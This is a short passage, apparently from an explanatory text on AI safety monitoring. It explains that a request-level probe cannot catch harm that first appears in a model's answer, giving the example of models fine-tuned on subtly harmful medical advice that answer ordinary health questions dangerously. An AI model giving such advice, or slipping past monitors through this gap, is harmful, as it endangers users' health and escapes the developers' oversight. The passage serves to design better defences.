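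A request monitor also can't detect harm that first appears in the answer. A model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice, as some of Kaplan's were, may give dangerous advice in reply to an ordinary health question. The request is harmless, so the probe should not flag it, and the developer needs a separate check on the answer.
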